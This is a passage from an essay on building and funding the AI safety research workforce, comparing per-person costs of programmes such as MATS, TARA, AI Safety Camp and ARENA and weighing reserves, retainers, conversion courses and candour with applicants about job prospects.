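When Kidd was raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, each additional fellow cost $40,800. Almost half of that is the stipend, which MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists as $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full twelve weeks. MATS also covers travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. Technical fellows may now cost more, because MATS's winter 2027 programme offers them up to $16,000 a month for computing, or about $44,000 over the programme.

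The $50,000 figure invented for the model was therefore not far off. At $40,800 a person, an expected researcher-year from the reserve costs about $260,000 instead of $318,000.

Much cheaper training exists. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course that ran in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025 for people who couldn't leave their jobs, studies or families for months. They met on Saturdays for 14 weeks, worked in pairs through an existing curriculum, and finished with a three-week project. The course cost an average of 899 Australian dollars (a little under US$600) per person, and 19 of the 21 participants finished. Volunteers did much of the organising and the venues were free, so TARA expects later courses to cost more. The course prepares people for programmes like MATS and doesn't replace them.

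AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into teams working on real projects, has spent between $600 and $3,000 per participant. An assessment the camp commissioned estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher. MATS would cost more per additional researcher even if none of its fellows would have become safety researchers without it. Paying more for MATS makes sense only if it produces better researchers or gets them to useful work sooner, which is plausible but not something these figures measure.

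The yearly cost of employing a researcher is harder to estimate. MATS's stipend would come to $83,200 over a full year, but this is best treated as a minimum because an employer also pays for management, computing and benefits. If a junior researcher costs $200,000 a year, as assumed earlier, employing one for a year costs about as much as five places at MATS.

### Would it be better to hire people now?

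Suppose a funder wants 200 people available in two years. An idle reserve would need to train 267 people, at a cost of about $11 million. Training 200 and employing them for the two years would cost about $88 million. The extra $77 million would buy 400 researcher-years of safety work, at about $193,000 each, whether or not a surge comes. Anyone who thinks ordinary safety research is worth that much should prefer employing researchers to keeping an idle reserve. The employed researchers would also be in better practice if a surge came.

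People doing useful work aren't really spare. When they move to something urgent, their projects stop, as product development did at Anthropic in April 2026. An organisation that wants staff it can reassign in this way should give some of them work that can wait, such as improving shared software or repeating old evaluations on new models.

Big grants are possible. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. At $200,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 800 researcher-years.

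Someone who runs a job board explained that many organisations lack the management to absorb more people. A frustrated applicant replied that if the problem were really urgent, safety employers would do what technology companies did during the pandemic, hiring quickly and training people who weren't quite ready. The applicant also asked why, if management was lacking, more money wasn't going into middle managers and onboarding.

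Limited supervision makes spare junior staff hard to use, but a funder can pay for an extra research manager before there is anyone for them to manage. Many of the companies in the pandemic comparison laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023. A safety organisation that grew because of one donor's enthusiasm could also end up laying people off.

### How could a reserve stay in touch?

A working reserve is cheap for safety funders because other employers pay the wages, but it matters which jobs people take. Security engineers practise a skill that safety employers are short of, and they are less likely to become capabilities researchers at a bank than at an AI company. Machine-learning engineers are easier to find, but many would need to catch up on safety research. University researchers are the easiest for the US government to borrow, because its main scheme for borrowing staff excludes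 for-profit companies, as LawAI points out.

One commenter advised rejected applicants to train elsewhere for a few years and then try again, which amounts to joining a working reserve. But nobody is responsible for telling these people when to try again or for checking what they have missed. A part-time course like TARA's could do some of that while they kept their jobs. It would cost a little under US$600 a person, or about $160,000 to refresh the training of all 267 members once.

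A register could be built from existing fellowship applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that organisations share a database of promising applicants they have turned down, since many forms already ask for permission to pass on applicants' details. Programmes could also let people who narrowly missed a place elsewhere go straight to the interview. Either measure would help now, even if demand never surges.

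A register that employers could use in an emergency needs more detail than that. LawAI sorts AI security specialists into eight groups, including model evaluation, hardware and data forensics, so that agencies can see which skills they lack. It wants agencies to start by listing the relevant skills and clearances of their existing staff, which costs little and might identify people nobody had thought to ask.

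LawAI also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which here means keeping experts on retainer so that they can start quickly. The government could sign framework contracts with several suppliers of cleared specialists and order work from them at short notice. These contracts take a long time to set up, so the government has to arrange them before a crisis.

A retainer might also suit a reserve of fellowship graduates. Suppose a funder paid each of the 267 members $5,000 a year to take an annual skills test and keep their contact details up to date. Over two years, this would add about $2.7 million to the cost of training them, an increase of about a quarter. The retainer would pay for itself if members then did 87% as much work as freshly trained people, instead of the 70% assumed earlier. The funder would also see each year how many members still responded, and could stop paying those who didn't.

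### Fewer beginners?

The simplest alternative is to fund fewer beginner places. Cutting a hundred places at MATS would save about $4 million, enough to employ 20 researchers for a year if there were supervisors for them. The same cut at TARA would save much less, because each additional participant costs only about 382 Australian dollars. The argument for cutting places is strongest where each one costs a lot or takes up a mentor's time.

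University groups face a similar choice. In early 2025, one set of advice for their organisers recommended favouring graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a real contribution within two to three years. It suggested steering other technical students towards governance, where there is less established work to learn. The reason given was that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI could do nearly all remote jobs, so recruits needed to be able to contribute before then.

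By that reasoning a reserve is a poor investment, because its members might still be waiting when their skills stop being useful. A three-year window that starts in early 2025 ends in early 2028, but an organiser applying the same test today would get an end date of late 2028 or 2029. Anyone who thinks the deadline is still early 2028 has less than three years left and should be choosier than the advice suggests.

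The preference for graduate students is less convincing than the time limit. One reader replied that people with little safety experience had often done some of the best work, and that over two years undergraduates would often look more promising. The writer found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier for groups to recruit. Admissions to ARENA, a five-week technical course in London, offer some support for the reader's view. In selection for September 2025, ARENA noticed that current undergraduates did far better than before, and it accepted four, up from one the previous time. Groups could therefore judge people by what they can already do, regardless of their year of study.

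The advice was also to keep groups alive by writing things down and training successors, because finding a new leader is much easier than reviving a dead group. Ellen argues the same about training programmes in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, claiming that if institutions begin to create safety jobs, restarting a closed camp would cost more than having kept it going.

Ellen was asking for donations to the camp at the time and did not say how much a restart would cost. For $15,000, the organisers offered to support ten projects and stay available without running a full programme. That is less than half the cost of one MATS fellow, so the option doesn't need to be worth much to justify the expense.

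### Recruiting people who can already manage

Funders could also put the money into people with ten or fifteen years' experience. The case for this in 2026 was roughly as follows. AI safety needs managers, communicators and operations staff, and mid-career people have spent years doing those jobs. Recruiters can check their records and approach them without waiting for applications. They lack knowledge of AI safety, but might learn it to a reasonable standard with a week's reading and a weekend workshop.

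Fellowships are a bad fit for a manager with a mortgage, who would have to resign and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no job promised at the end. The proposed replacement begins with an invitation and is modelled on an event called Praxis, whose organisers searched competition results for the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. The debaters did some reading, spent two days with speakers from the field, and then got help with applications. Under the proposal, anyone who wanted to continue would get a grant to pay for their career change and would then meet possible co-founders and advisers.

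A week of reading may be enough for someone who will run payroll or organise events, but that seems less likely for a research manager, who has to notice when a project has gone wrong. One reader was sceptical for this reason, and also thought the obstacles might usefully select for committed people. They also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. People who run fellowships might add that a two-day event is a very short trial for a future founder.

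*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the trade-off from the employer's side, at least for senior operations jobs. Candidates tend to be either committed but junior, or experienced but not especially concerned about AI risk. A workshop might make some of the experienced candidates more concerned, but it can't give the junior ones ten years' experience. Some employers may also be discouraging people they need. In the discussion under *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety*, a commenter had heard from several people that candidates from other careers could seem "too rigid and rule-bound".

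Kidd has planned a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. Few programmes train security specialists, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that the value of new ones depends on how models such as Anthropic's Mythos change security work.

Experienced recruits also make a reserve of juniors more useful, because they can supervise some of the juniors. Those who decide against moving now return to jobs where they keep using their management skills, so an attempt to recruit them may add to the working reserve even if it fails.

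### Could training wait for the signal?

A conversion course teaches safety research to people who already have most of the technical background. If the course were short enough, funders could prepare it now and pay for students only when demand rose.

Existing timetables suggest that training could be organised quickly. ARENA opened applications on 6 June 2025 and finished the course on 3 October, 17 weeks later, but teaching and projects took up only the last five weeks. TARA went from announcement to its preparatory week in about seven weeks. A course with TARA's preparation time and ARENA's length would take about three months. If its graduates could then do useful work, the lead time in the model would be three months, and an idle reserve that only saved those months would cost a little over $1 million per researcher-year.

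ARENA's participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 10.8 weeks, instead of the course's four. This suggests that a motivated engineer might learn the basics in under three months without a course, though the estimate comes from people who had just finished a course they enjoyed and had never tried learning the material on their own. They also rated their own skill at evaluating language models as 7.0 out of 10 at the end, up from 4.2, but nobody tested whether an employer would have agreed.

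As with refresher courses, the bigger worry is finding people to teach in a surge. ARENA's guest speakers came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A standby course would need instructors who had agreed in advance to teach, and someone to update the material every few months. It could take the working reserve first, because its members need the least teaching.

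Staff exchanges with governments could also shorten the delay for experienced people who know the subject but not how an agency works. A researcher who spends six months at an agency learns its procedures, and its officials learn whom to call. LawAI wants Congress to consider opening the US staff-loan scheme to companies that employ AI security specialists, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would matter because a company could lend staff to the agency that tests its models. Exchanges don't increase the number of skilled people, so they help more with a crisis of a few weeks than with years of extra work.

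### What do trainees pay?

Members of an idle reserve bear much of its cost themselves, so funders' budgets leave that part out. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes someone who began a full-time move into AI safety in March 2025 and spent roughly the first seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. At MATS's stipend of $6,400 a month, seven months are worth about $45,000, more than MATS spends on an additional fellow. The essay recommends starting useful work without waiting for approval, but only to people with enough money to fall back on.

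That condition excludes many people. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, had been trying to move from freelance web design into AI safety since late 2025 and was still trying in June. Another would-be career changer, with small children and a demanding job, wrote that there was no point in applying if employers could fill every post with graduates of elite colleges, and wanted to know whether that was the case.

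People can finish training still unsure of finding work in the field. ARENA covers travel and accommodation but pays no stipend, so participants give up about a month's income. At the end of the September 2025 course, 4 of the 27 participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work, including some who were already doing such work, and 23 were applying or planning to. Those who go on to further fellowships can spend a year on two or three of them, when they might have been promoted elsewhere.

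Much of the resentment comes from disappointed expectations. One critic compared the field to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after the first 50 customers. The advertisement was true, but people who crossed town for nothing may not come back. The critic suggested that the restaurant keep advertising but say how many portions there are.

A reserve makes this more pressing, because it deliberately trains more people than there are jobs for. In the invented example, there is a 30% chance of a surge, and employers would take 200 of the 267 trainees if it came. A trainee would therefore have about a 22% chance of getting the job they were training for. Programme staff who knew this and told applicants only about an urgent need for talent would be misleading them.

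Programmes can't tell in advance which fellows will be surplus, so they should tell all applicants the odds before they accept a place. The most useful figure is the share of recent graduates who have a paid safety job a year later, not counting further fellowships or self-funded research. Programmes should also report how many graduates didn't reply. If funders are paying for some places in case of a surge, applicants should know that too, along with what the programme will do for them during the wait, such as whether it will offer a refresher and a yearly email or nothing.

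This would put some people off, mostly those with little money, and the reserve might fill with people who can afford to wait. Retainers or part-time courses would reduce that problem. Keeping quiet would only delay the disappointment until people had quit their jobs, and those who feel tricked are unlikely to respond when the surge comes.

Defenders of large programmes can reply that trainees who never get a safety job haven't wasted their time, because the training is valuable in other careers. This is often true for technical trainees. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply equally to general AI development, and a graduate who can build and test language models should be able to find well-paid work. TARA took up participants' Saturdays but let them keep their jobs, so they risked little by taking part.

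But some of the jobs that reward these skills best are the ones safety funders least want to fill, which is why ARENA selects people who seem likely to choose safety. The reply is also weaker for a manager who gave up a good salary, or for someone who spent three months on a question that only safety researchers ask. Even a technical fellow might have gained as much from an ordinary internship, with better pay and a clearer route to a job. A programme that relies on this reply should be able to show that its graduates outside AI safety do at least as well as similar people who never took part.
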